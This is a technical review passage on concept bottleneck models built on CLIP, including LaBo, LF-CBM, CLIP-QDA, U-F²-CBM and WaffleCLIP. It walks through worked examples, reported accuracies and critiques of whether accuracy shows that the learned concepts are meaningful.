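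The second sum measures coverage. For each candidate concept c₁ of the class, it adds the text similarity φ between c₁ and the closest concept c₂ in the set. Adding "orange bill" to a set that contains "orange beak" hardly changes this sum, while adding "black face" may raise it a lot. A function whose gains shrink in this way as the set grows is called submodular. If a submodular function also never decreases as the set grows, repeatedly adding the concept that raises it most gives a set whose score is provably within a constant factor of the best possible.

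D(c) is high when a concept points to only a few classes, but the formula does not require the class GPT-3 was describing to be one of them.

### From image embedding to class score

The final layer of LaBo is a matrix with one weight for every pair of class and concept. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so no concept can count against a class. Removing the softmax lowered average accuracy with one training image per class from 63.0% to 52.7%. Before training, each class gets higher weights on the concepts that GPT-3 wrote for it, so LaBo starts out much like DCLIP without class names.

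The cardinal from the first section, with its invented embedding (0.60, 0.80, 0), shows the whole calculation. Suppose that the concept vectors are (0.45, 0, 0.89) for "a red crest", (0.15, 0.20, 0.97) for "a thick orange beak" and (0.20, 0.10, 0.97) for "yellow wheels". The concept scores are then 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20. Training has produced these weights:

| Class | A red crest (0.27) | A thick orange beak (0.25) | Yellow wheels (0.20) | Class score |
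|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.259 |
| Toucan | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.249 |
| School bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.212 |

The cardinal's score is 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.259, the highest of the three. The crest accounts for 0.189 of it, so the explanation would be that the model predicted "cardinal" mainly because of the red crest.

The same score can be computed without any concepts. Adding up the three concept vectors with the cardinal's weights gives the single vector (0.365, 0.05, 0.914), and its dot product with the image embedding is 0.60 × 0.365 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.259. A bottleneck of this kind is always equivalent to a plain linear classifier with one vector per class. The concepts divide each class vector into named pieces, and shuffling the names would not change any prediction. The explanation is therefore only as good as the match between each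 name and its vector, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### LaBo against a linear probe

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. They used 11 datasets, including common objects, birds, aircraft, food, human actions and skin tumours. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
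|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.69 | 65.13 | 72.33 | 77.38 | 81.53 | 87.38 |
| LaBo | 63.35 | 68.10 | 72.08 | 76.19 | 79.11 | 85.72 |

LaBo is far more accurate than a linear probe with one image per class, but slightly less accurate from four images on. Its one-image lead was largest on familiar categories, with 91.1% against 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 80.4% against 57.8% on food. On flowers it did worse than the probe, 82.1% against 88.1%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to GPT-3 writing largely non-visual sentences about flowers.

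The linear probe is a weak baseline when images are scarce because it doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's zero-shot classifier does, and it reached 75.5% on ImageNet with a model of the same size in tests by Pratt and colleagues. LaBo reached 72.6% with 16 images per class. LaBo's advantage over the probe therefore shows that text helps when labels are few, but class names helped more than LaBo's concepts did.

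With the full training set, the content of the concepts hardly affects accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are good. On ImageNet, LaBo reached 83.97% with concepts from the largest GPT-3 model and 83.96% with concepts from the smallest. Definitions from the dictionary WordNet gave 83.93% and sentences from Wikipedia 84.07%. Choosing concepts at random from GPT-3's candidates lowered accuracy by 0.65 points on average over the 11 datasets. With one image per class, the largest GPT-3 model beat the smallest by 8 points on ImageNet, so the text does matter as a starting point.

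Putting class names back into the concepts also made little difference, adding less than two points on five datasets with 16 images per class.

On CIFAR-100, with the same CLIP backbone, LaBo reached 69.1% accuracy, and the PCBM with text embeddings reached 60.0% in its final published version (56.0% in the earlier version that Yang and colleagues cite). LaBo matched the hybrid PCBM with text embeddings, which also reached 69.1%, without using a residual. However, LaBo used 5,000 concepts, about ten times the PCBM's 527, and its softmax never makes a weight exactly zero. Every class score is therefore a sum over all the concepts, and the top three in an explanation may account for only a small part of it.

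Yang and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers judge the five concepts with the largest weights for each of 20 classes per dataset. Factuality was the share of ten photographs of the class that workers said fitted the concept, and groundability was the same share for the ten photographs that CLIP ranked highest for the concept. Averaged over the 11 datasets, factuality was 24.0% and groundability 14.1%. Groundability was higher, at 22.5%, when concepts were chosen at random, which suggests that selecting for discriminability favours concepts that CLIP matches poorly.

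The average ratings don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their bottlenecks are "largely coherent, factual, and groundable by CLIP", although on ImageNet LaBo's concepts scored higher than the WordNet and Wikipedia ones. The ratings are rough because two workers agreed about 70% of the time and the tiny CIFAR images were hard to judge. But some published examples are plainly wrong. The three concepts with the largest weights for "horse" on CIFAR-10 include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a pickup truck, and the model still classified 97.8% of the test images correctly.

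### Other classifiers on the same scores

Two later models keep CLIP's concept scores but change how they are used. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-QDA*, noticed that the scores for a concept such as "pointy-eared" have two peaks, one at low scores for cars and one at high scores for cats. Their classifier describes each class's scores by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own averages and correlations between concepts. It then picks the class under which the image's scores are most probable, allowing for how common each class is. All of its parameters are statistics of the training data, so it needs no iterative training. An explanation gives the smallest change in one concept's score that would change the predicted class.

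With 20 concepts for architectural monuments, CLIP-QDA reached 89% accuracy, against 77% for a linear layer on the same scores. With 25 concepts for indoor scenes, it reached 81% against 77%. On ImageNet, with about 5,000 concepts, it reached only 60%, against 81% for the linear layer. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the drop to the Gaussian assumption, which fits worse as concepts are added. A shortage of training data probably contributes too, because ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class from which to estimate about 12.5 million correlations among the concepts.

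Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, wanted a short list of concepts for each image, whereas a sparse final layer gives one for each class. They multiply every CLIP score by a gate that is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). A second set of trained weights uses the image embedding to compute the probability that each gate is on, and a penalty pulls these probabilities towards one in 10,000. With a mid-sized CLIP model, the gates raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.9% to 79.3% and left 7% of the 4,505 concepts on, which is still about 310 per image. On CUB, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.5% with about 28 of 211 concepts on.

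Discarding 93% of the concepts surprisingly makes the classifier more accurate. Part of the gain may come from less overfitting, but the gates probably also add information. The gate for "a red crest" is trained on class labels and never uses the text "a red crest", so the pattern of open gates can itself encode the class, which would be leakage. A gate also can't restore a concept that is in the image but that CLIP scored at zero.

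Two of the three researchers, Panousis and Marcos, later tested gates of this kind on datasets with human concept labels. In *Clarity* (2026), they found that high accuracy often came with reduced precision, the share of switched-on concepts that the labels confirm.

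## Label-free bottlenecks for any image model (2023)

LaBo and the PCBMs with text vectors both need CLIP's image encoder as their backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues removed this restriction with a method that later papers call LF-CBM. It accepts any frozen image network as the backbone and trains a new concept layer on top to reproduce CLIP's concept scores. The finished classifier doesn't need CLIP.

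### Three prompts and five filters

Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, which things usually surround it and which broader categories it belongs to. Each question came with two worked examples, which were the same for every dataset, and GPT-3 answered it twice to reduce the effect of chance. For "goldfish", the question about features produced answers such as "bright orange color", "a long, flowing tail" and "orange fins". The question about surroundings added concepts such as "a bowl" and "a gas station" to the list for CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. For CUB, the researchers used only the question about features.

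Five filters then shorten the list. The CIFAR-10 example in the paper's appendix started with 177 concepts:

| Filter deletes a concept if | Examples deleted | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| its text similarity to another concept is above 0.9 | "a street" (too close to "a road") | 154 |
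| its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below a cutoff | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| its trained neuron agrees with CLIP's scores by less than 0.45 | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The text similarities combine results from CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. The cutoff for CLIP scores was 0.25 for CIFAR, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the thresholds mainly by trial and error, aiming for the most useful explanations. The filters barely affect accuracy, as discussed in a later section.

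The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that the training images don't show, yet it deleted "legs" and "long legs" from a dataset that includes many horses and deer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP gives low scores on CIFAR's tiny images. So the filter removes concepts that CLIP fails to match to the images, whether or not the images show them.

### Training a concept layer to copy CLIP

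CLIP next scores every training image against every concept, producing a matrix P with one row per image and one column per concept. For ImageNet, P has 1.28 million rows and several thousand columns.

The concept layer is a second matrix, W_c. It multiplies the backbone's activations f(x) to give one score per concept:

f_c(x) = W_c f(x)

Each row of W_c acts as a neuron for one concept. The rows start out random, with no connection to their concepts. A list q holds a neuron's scores on all the training images, and training adjusts the neuron until q resembles the CLIP column for its concept.

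The idea comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for naming the neurons of trained networks. It records a neuron's activations on a set of images and picks the word whose CLIP scores on the same images best match those activations. LF-CBM instead starts with a fixed word and adjusts the neuron to match that word's scores.

Both methods need a measure of how well two lists match. Oikarinen and Weng found that the plain cosine between the lists performs poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. LF-CBM uses a measure called cos cubed:

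sim = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ × ‖p̄³‖)

Here p is the CLIP column, and a bar means the list has been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cube applies to each entry separately. Training maximises the sum of this similarity over all concepts.

To see what the cube does, suppose 10 of 1,000 training images show a red crest, and CLIP's centred score for "a red crest" is 3 on each of them. The scores on the other 990 images are noise, with 480 at 1 and 510 at −1. Two neurons could be trained on these scores, one that copies the noise exactly and gives 0 to the crested birds, and one that responds equally to the ten crested birds and to nothing else.

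| Neuron | Plain cosine | Cos cubed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the noise, misses the crests | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Responds only to the crests | 0.29 | 0.94 |

Plain cosine similarity gives a higher score to the neuron that misses every crest, because 990 small agreements add up to more than ten large ones. Cubing turns a 3 into a 27 and leaves a 1 unchanged, so the ten crested birds dominate the score. Cubing also keeps the sign, so images that score far below average count against a concept.

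Oikarinen and colleagues compared similarity measures on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct name is its ImageNet class. Averaged over four sets of images, plain cosine similarity gave the correct name for 10.4% of neurons and cos cubed for 63.3%. The best measure from CLIP-Dissect, SoftWPMI, reached 76.8%, but it isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't train a layer with it.

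This training works with any backbone because it compares two lists that each contain one number per image, and never compares a backbone vector with a text vector. The backbone's activations can therefore have any length and any meaning. After training, an image passes through only the backbone, W_c and the final layer.

The concept scores still depend on CLIP. If the images that CLIP ranks highest for "a red crest" are cardinals photographed from behind, the neuron learns to respond to those. Oikarinen and colleagues call 0.45 a good indicator of "faithful concept representation", but the filter can't catch this error because it only measures how closely the neuron matches CLIP, not whether the concept appears in the image.

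A concept neuron can also match CLIP's scores without detecting the concept. For CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 backbone already trained to classify the 200 bird species, so a neuron on top of it could match CLIP's scores for "a red crest" fairly well by recognising the species that score high.

### The final layer and its accuracy

The final layer is a linear classifier trained on class labels with nearly the same penalty as PCBM, including the 0.99 weight on absolute values. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the penalty strength until each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights are non-zero.

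The method explains a decision by multiplying each normalised concept score by its weight for the predicted class and listing the largest products. A concept with a below-average score can also contribute, and the explanation lists it with "NOT" in front. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head", and "NOT a rosy breast" raised the class score further.

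The accuracies below are in percent. "Sparse original" is the original backbone with a new final layer that also has 25 to 35 weights per class but uses the backbone's unnamed activations.

| Dataset | Original network | Sparse original | LF-CBM | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 | 824 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 | 211 |
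| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 | 4,505 |

Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single Nvidia P100 GPU. Most of that time was spent saving the activations of CLIP and the backbone, which later models trained on the same dataset can reuse.

Oikarinen and colleagues concluded from these results that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, because LF-CBM does about as well as the sparse original. On three datasets it does better. One likely reason is that each concept score is a weighted sum of all the backbone's activations, so 30 weights on concept scores can draw on far more of the backbone than 30 weights on single activations. Without the sparsity penalty, LF-CBM reached 74.09% accuracy on ImageNet and 48.25% on Places365, but the ten largest contributions then explained almost none of a decision.

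The paper also reports a large lead over PCBM, about 15 points on CUB. Most of that lead probably comes from the backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same CUB backbone as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but they report its accuracy as 76.7%, while the PCBM paper reports 61.2%. Each method lost 2.4 points relative to the accuracy reported for its own backbone.

The accuracy results address the worry that people would not adopt an interpretable model if it were much less accurate. Accuracy is not direct evidence of concept quality, so Oikarinen and colleagues relied on the filters and on human raters to assess the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that most papers on bottlenecks supervised by image-text models still focus mainly on accuracy, so the quality of the learned concepts remains unclear.

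When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concept list a second time with the same prompts, accuracy was 71.89%, almost identical to before, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. Both sets of explanations looked relevant to the images, and the accuracies were too close to help choose between them.

### Correcting the model by hand

A CBM should also let people correct its mistakes, and Oikarinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first was to change a concept score for one image. The ImageNet model had labelled a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, with a score of 2.70 for the concept "a hat". Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer".

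The second way is to change the weights of the final layer, which affects every image. They looked for mistakes where the strongest concepts seemed right for the picture but the class was wrong. In one, the model had called a hamper a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so they chose the concept "made of rope or string", raised its weight for "hamper" by an amount Δw and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount:

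Δw = (Δa + b) / (2s)

Here Δa is the wrong class's lead over the right one, b is the margin by which the right class should win, and s is the concept's score on the image. If the lead is 1.0, the margin 0.5 and the score 3, Δw is 0.25. "Hamper" then gains 0.75 and "shopping basket" loses 0.75, so "hamper" leads by 0.5.

Five such edits changed ten weights. On the 50,000 validation images, they corrected 38 predictions and introduced 17 errors, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Accuracy rose 4.2 points on the 500 validation images of the ten affected classes. Oikarinen and colleagues chose to report five edits that helped, apparently judged on the same validation images, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

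The formula guarantees that an edit fixes the image it was designed for, whatever the neuron measures. The other images the edit corrects are better evidence, because they suggest that the neuron called "made of rope or string" scores higher on hampers than on shopping baskets. The cause might be the weave or anything else that tends to separate the two classes, such as a bathroom in the background.

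### What the raters judged

Oikarinen and colleagues added a user study on Mechanical Turk after the conference version of the paper. The first task tested whether the neurons match their names. Raters saw the ten validation images that activated a neuron most and scored from 1 to 5 how well its concept described them. Three raters judged each of the 4,505 neurons in the ImageNet model. For comparison, other raters judged the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of the original ResNet-50, using names assigned by CLIP-Dissect.

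The LF-CBM neurons scored 3.91 on average and the ResNet-50 neurons 3.65. Raters agreed or strongly agreed with the neuron's name in 76.4% of judgements for LF-CBM and 65.2% for ResNet-50. Four of the researchers repeated the task without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their scores were lower, but LF-CBM still scored higher than ResNet-50 (3.66 against 3.30).

This supports the claim that the names usually fit the top-ranked images. The advantage over a network not trained to have nameable neurons is modest, and a neuron can pass without detecting its concept. If the top ten images for "a red crest" are all cardinals, the raters will agree with the name even if the neuron responds to cardinals as a whole. The task also doesn't measure how often the neuron gives a low score to an image with a crest.

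In the second task, raters compared explanations of the same correct prediction. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most, without numbers. The task used 350 images, with three ratings per image for each of three comparisons, for a total of 3,150 judgements. Raters preferred LF-CBM to the original network in 64.2% of cases and to the sparse original in 65.2%. When the researchers excluded raters who had given contradictory answers, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%.

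The third comparison was between the ordinary LF-CBM and the version without sparsity, and raters had no clear preference. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected raters to prefer the sparse model. They suggest that the two models often have similar top-five lists, although those five concepts account for 60 to 70% of a decision in the sparse model and only a few percent in the dense one. Raters who saw only the concept names could not see this difference. The most common reason they gave for a preference was that an explanation was "more relevant to the image", which can be true of a list that contributes very little to the prediction.

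Oikarinen and colleagues also say that their method works best where CLIP works well. For medical images with existing concept labels, they recommend methods that use the labels.

### How later work uses the recipe

LF-CBM has become a standard baseline, and researchers have reused individual parts of it. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses its prompt templates with newer language models such as DeepSeek-V3. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses its cos-cubed objective to train a layer of named concepts to match CLIP's scores. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticizes LF-CBM for placing all its concepts at one level of abstraction.

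The freedom to choose a backbone has mattered less than one might expect. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), CLIP has become the predominant backbone for CBMs. The LF-CBM baseline in *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the same CLIP model as backbone and teacher. The concept layer then has little to learn, because using the text embeddings as its rows would reproduce the teacher's scores almost exactly. The result is close to a PCBM with text vectors.

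Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, simplified the method further. They kept LF-CBM's prompts and first four filters but used CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores. Their task was to recognise 200 actions, such as "pedaling", in photographs of people. They hoped that a bottleneck of concepts like "kettle" and "music stand" would hide a person's gender from the classifier.

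The bottleneck reached 41.5% accuracy, against 44.1% for a dense classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. Tong and colleagues also measured bias amplification, which is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the predicted action than from the true action, after allowing for the model's errors. Bias amplification was 8.2% for the bottleneck and 8.7% for the dense classifier. Few of the concepts related to gender, so the researchers suspect leakage.

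One of their examples shows how a reader could miss this. For a photograph of someone frying food, the largest contributions came from "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", which look sensible. But 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the top eight. Keeping only the top 25 changed the prediction from "frying" to "cooking". Their final layer was much less sparse than the one Oikarinen and colleagues trained, so the example doesn't apply directly to the original LF-CBM.

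Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, adapted the method to classifiers that learn new classes in stages. They replaced the teacher, CLIP, with SigLIP, a later image-text model, and added a penalty that keeps the scores of old concept neurons close to their earlier values when new neurons are added. They tested how much the teacher's scores matter by adding random noise to the matrix P. On CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged over the stages was 68.8% without noise and 67.9% when the noise was as strong as the signal.

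Javadi and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It also means that accuracy would barely show whether a teacher's scores were half noise. The noise may have damaged the concepts less than it seems, though, because independent errors on thousands of images largely cancel out when one neuron is fit to all of them. Repeated errors, such as a teacher making the same mistake on every cardinal, would not cancel out this way, and this test did not cover them.

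### Removing CLIP

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to CLIP as a teacher for a different reason. They argue that if CLIP supplies the concept scores, people interpret a specialist network through CLIP's measure of similarity. The network may also pick up CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to respond to words written in an image.

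Their replacement, U-F²-CBM, needs only a finished classifier, unlabelled images, the class names and a text encoder that was trained on text alone. It first embeds a prompt such as "an image of a goldfish" for each class. A small network then maps the classifier's image features into the same text space. Training adjusts this network until the similarities between an image and the class prompts reproduce the probabilities that the original classifier gave. The concept scores and class scores follow without further training:

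concept scores = f̃ · Cᵀ
class scores = f̃ · CᵀC · Uᵀ

Here f̃ is the mapped image, C contains the text embeddings of the concepts, and U contains those of the class prompts. The weight between a concept and a class is the similarity of their text embeddings. By default, the concepts are the 20,000 most common English words, excluding class names and their synonyms and broader categories.

U-F²-CBM reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and 86.4% with the best of about 40 networks. Sammani and colleagues compare the first figure with 67.5% for an LF-CBM that used the same word list but CLIP's version of ResNet-50. Oikarinen and colleagues had used the ImageNet version, and their LF-CBM without a sparsity penalty reached 74.09%, about the same as U-F²-CBM. This is the closer comparison, because U-F²-CBM has no sparsity penalty either.

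The concept scores are less closely tied to the image than CLIP's. Training only requires an image to be mapped close to the right class names, so "orange" can score high for a goldfish of any colour because the two words are close in the text encoder's space. Sammani and colleagues found that the class "drake", a duck, was associated with "Rihanna" and "lyric", and "African grey", a parrot, with "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania". They say such concepts contribute only about 0.01% of a class score, that a concept list written for ImageNet reduces the problem, and that CLIP-based models have it too. These mistakes do not reduce accuracy, but they show that a concept can get its score from the class name.

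Sammani and colleagues also ran interventions. A language model wrote five concepts for each of ten ImageNet classes, and setting the five concepts for an image's class to zero lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 76.0% with a ResNet-50. The predictions therefore depend on those concepts, but the test did not compare this drop with the effect of removing five unrelated ones. It also can't show whether the concepts were in the images. To check this, they compared the concepts their method detected with those CLIP detected, and reported an agreement of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

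## Random words in place of descriptions (2023 to 2024)

Label-free methods assume that the meaning of the words in a concept list matters. Roth and colleagues tested this in 2023 on DCLIP, the simplest of these methods, by replacing GPT-3's descriptors with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets stayed the same.

### From shared descriptors to random strings

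Some entries in GPT-3's lists gave reason to doubt them. One class was both "steamed" and "fried", another had "a sour and spicy smell", and Peking duck, the dish, had "webbed feet". "Waffling around for Performance" therefore first tested giving every class the same handful of descriptors, drawn at random from all the lists for a dataset. A waffle and a plate of sushi might both have "a round shape". Shared descriptors can't distinguish the classes, yet average accuracy with the smaller CLIP model was 58.16%, compared with 58.56% with each class's own descriptors and 57.34% with none.

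WaffleCLIP then replaced the descriptors entirely with random words or characters, in prompts such as "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud" or "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". The random part has as many words, and as many characters per word, as the average class name in the dataset, so its length needs no tuning. Each class gets 30 random endings, 15 made of words and 15 made of characters. As in DCLIP, the class score is the mean similarity between the image and the class's prompts.

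The number 30 isn't critical. One pair of endings beat plain CLIP, between four and 15 pairs were enough to compete with DCLIP, and doubling the 30 to 60 changed little. More prompts add very little computation, because CLIP embeds the texts only once. Roth and colleagues mixed words with characters because each kind did best on some datasets and worst on others, while the mixture was never the worst of the three on average.

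These are the average accuracies over the eight datasets, in percent:

| CLIP model | Class name only | GPT-3 descriptors | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.34 | 58.56 | 58.57 |
| ViT-L/14 | 67.34 | 69.14 | 68.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.51 | 54.77 | 54.20 |

The near-perfect tie in the first row is partly luck. GPT-3's descriptors were slightly better with the other two models, and better on some datasets, such as pets and textures. Random text was more than two points better on flowers, and it was also better on cars, where the descriptors lowered accuracy below plain CLIP's. Roth and colleagues suggest that related cars got nearly the same descriptors, which moved their embeddings closer together.

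### What each control isolates

Several further tests with the smallest model change one thing at a time:

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| The class's own GPT-3 descriptors | 58.56 |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 57.55 |
| One random set of GPT-3 descriptors, shared by all classes | 58.16 |
| A separate random set for each class | 56.82 |
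| A separate random set for each class, five times as large | 58.02 |
| The whole list of another class | 55.03 |

Shuffling the words in a list keeps its vocabulary but destroys its phrases, and it lowered accuracy by one point. Swapping whole lists between classes keeps the phrases but attaches them to the wrong class. This lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, to well below plain CLIP's, so the text does affect accuracy. The drop came from ImageNet, scenes, textures and satellite images. The swap made almost no difference on birds (52.52% against 52.47%) or pets.

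Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-fitting descriptor, which lowered accuracy. In another test, they added random noise directly to each class name's embedding and averaged 30 noisy copies. With little noise, accuracy matched plain CLIP's, and more noise lowered it. The gain therefore depends on passing varied text through CLIP's text encoder.

### The averaging account

Roth and colleagues conclude that most of DCLIP's gain comes from averaging over many versions of a prompt. Each wording shifts the embedding of a class differently, and the average keeps what the wordings share, which is the class name. In this example, the photograph shows a waffle and the similarities are invented.

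| Ending | "Waffle" prompt | "Pancake" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| foot loud | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| jmhj, !J#m | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| aks@, pg2f | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A model that used only the second ending would classify the waffle as a pancake. The mean gives the correct label, although none of the endings describes waffles.

Each similarity can be split into three parts: how well the image fits the class name, how well it fits the ending, and an effect specific to that combination. CLIP's text encoder doesn't add up its inputs like this, but the split accounts for most of the results in the table of controls. If all classes share the same endings, the second part is equal for every class and can't change the ranking. Averaging over the endings then shrinks the combination effects, so the ranking depends mainly on the class name.

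If each class has its own random endings, the second part differs between classes and adds errors. Larger sets reduce these differences, which would explain why accuracy recovered from 56.82% to 58.02%. Swapped lists are the worst case because all the descriptors in a list favor the same kind of image. If "waffle" inherits the goldfish's "orange fins", photographs of goldfish get higher scores for "waffle". On this account, picking the best-fitting prompt is also a poor idea, because it often selects the prompt whose ending distorts the score most.

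The account is less good at explaining why averaging many wordings gives a better class vector than a single clean prompt. The noise test could hardly have improved on plain CLIP, because noise that is equally likely in every direction averages back to the starting point. The improvement with random text must therefore come from a shift that the text encoder produces consistently. One possible cause is that a single template biases the scores. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) reports that images resembling the empty template "a photo of a" also get higher scores with the full prompt, and that templates raise accuracy overall but turn some correct answers into errors.

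Random text also scored slightly higher than hand-written templates. Roth and colleagues averaged 30 of the 80 templates that came with CLIP and reached 55.58% accuracy over eleven datasets, compared with 56.31% for random text. This may be because every WaffleCLIP prompt still begins with "A photo of a", which suits photographs better than CLIP templates such as "a tattoo of a {class}".

This explanation only covers models with the class name in every prompt. Random words also do well as concepts in bottlenecks with a trained final layer. Those bottlenecks contain no class names, so the result needs a different explanation.

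### What random text did not replace

Roth and colleagues counted how many predictions changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when they added text to the class name. GPT-3's descriptors changed many more predictions than random text did, even on satellite images and food, where random text was more accurate. The two evidently affect CLIP differently. But a changed prediction is not evidence that CLIP understood the descriptor, since swapped lists must also have changed many predictions, mostly for the worse.

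With the larger model, random text alone reached 68.95%, descriptors alone 69.14%, and both together 69.53%. Extra prompts probably don't explain the gain from combining them, since doubling the amount of random text had little effect. Natural phrases therefore seem to add something that random strings lack, but they improve the result by only about half a point.

Roth and colleagues found that adding a single broad word for what the classes have in common helped more than DCLIP's descriptors. They gave GPT-3 a dataset's class names, asked what they had in common, and added the answer to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a peking duck". This raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96% and needs no averaging. The added word can also clarify an ambiguous class name, such as "boxer" in a dataset of pet breeds. For ImageNet and the textures dataset, GPT-3's answers were too general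 to use, such as "object", so Roth and colleagues left those prompts unchanged.

The researchers then swapped the category words between datasets. On pets, "breed" gave 86.73% accuracy and the best wrong word gave 83.65%, below plain CLIP's 85.06%. On food, the right word also did best. On satellite images, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, but "food" raised it almost as much, to 47.81%. On birds, "land use" did slightly better than "bird". So even with category words, some of the gain doesn't depend on what the word means.

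The best result with the smallest model was 60.21%, from combining category words, random text and GPT-3's descriptors. Removing the descriptors lowered it to 59.47%. Adding them helped most on satellite images, where the result rose from 48.51% to 51.64%, and did not help on birds or food. With the larger model, category words added only 0.17 points to random text, perhaps because that model already associates each name with its usual meaning.

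Higher accuracy can be weak evidence that the descriptions are correct, as the aircraft dataset shows. GPT-3 described the A300, an airliner, as having "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", which fits a camera, and the Tornado, a fighter jet, as a "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud". GPT-3's descriptors still gave higher accuracy than random text, 26.94% against 25.66%. Random text combined with the category word "aircraft" reached 28.44%.

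### Using the class name only once

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of descriptors' meaning from the effect of averaging, using the setup described earlier in which only one prompt per class contains the class name. They compared GPT-3's original descriptor lists for each class, a random assignment of descriptors to classes, and their own method, which uses labelled images to select five descriptors per class. The table gives accuracy in percent with the smallest CLIP model.

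| Dataset | Name only | GPT-3's lists | Random assignment | Selected with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 61.88 | 62.57 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51.69 | 51.79 | 52.00 | 53.80 |
| Satellite images | 40.92 | 43.31 | 41.46 | 49.89 |
| Scenes | 39.01 | 39.91 | 38.98 | 42.64 |
| Textures | 43.09 | 43.09 | 43.24 | 47.23 |
| Flowers | 62.81 | 62.97 | 62.81 | 66.37 |

Each figure uses the class-name weight that gave the best accuracy. A very large weight reproduces plain CLIP, so even useless descriptors can't do much worse than the first column, and only gains over it are informative. GPT-3's lists gained 2.4 points on satellite images and 0.9 on scenes. Elsewhere they did no better than the random assignment, give or take 0.2 points. With ALIGN, an image-text model from Google, the two assignments differed by at most 0.4 points on every dataset.

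Without class names, descriptions written by the language model Llama 3 reached 11.65% accuracy on ImageNet and 3.47% on birds, while randomly assigned descriptions reached 0.08% and 0.43%. So CLIP does get some information from the descriptions, though far less than from the name. The selected descriptions reached 50.10% and 41.53%, but the selection method only had to choose among three candidates that CLIP had shortlisted by name. The 0.08% is about what guessing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes would give, so the two results are not directly comparable.

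Ma and colleagues conclude that descriptions help if they are well chosen. Their best evidence comes from a test, this time with the class name in every prompt, that takes the maximum score instead of the mean and so removes any benefit from averaging. GPT-3's lists did no better with the maximum than with the mean on any dataset, and usually did worse. The selected descriptions, scored by the maximum, beat the averaged GPT-3 lists on five of seven datasets, including by 3.15 points on birds and 9.81 on satellite images. They were more than a point worse on ImageNet and its newer test set.

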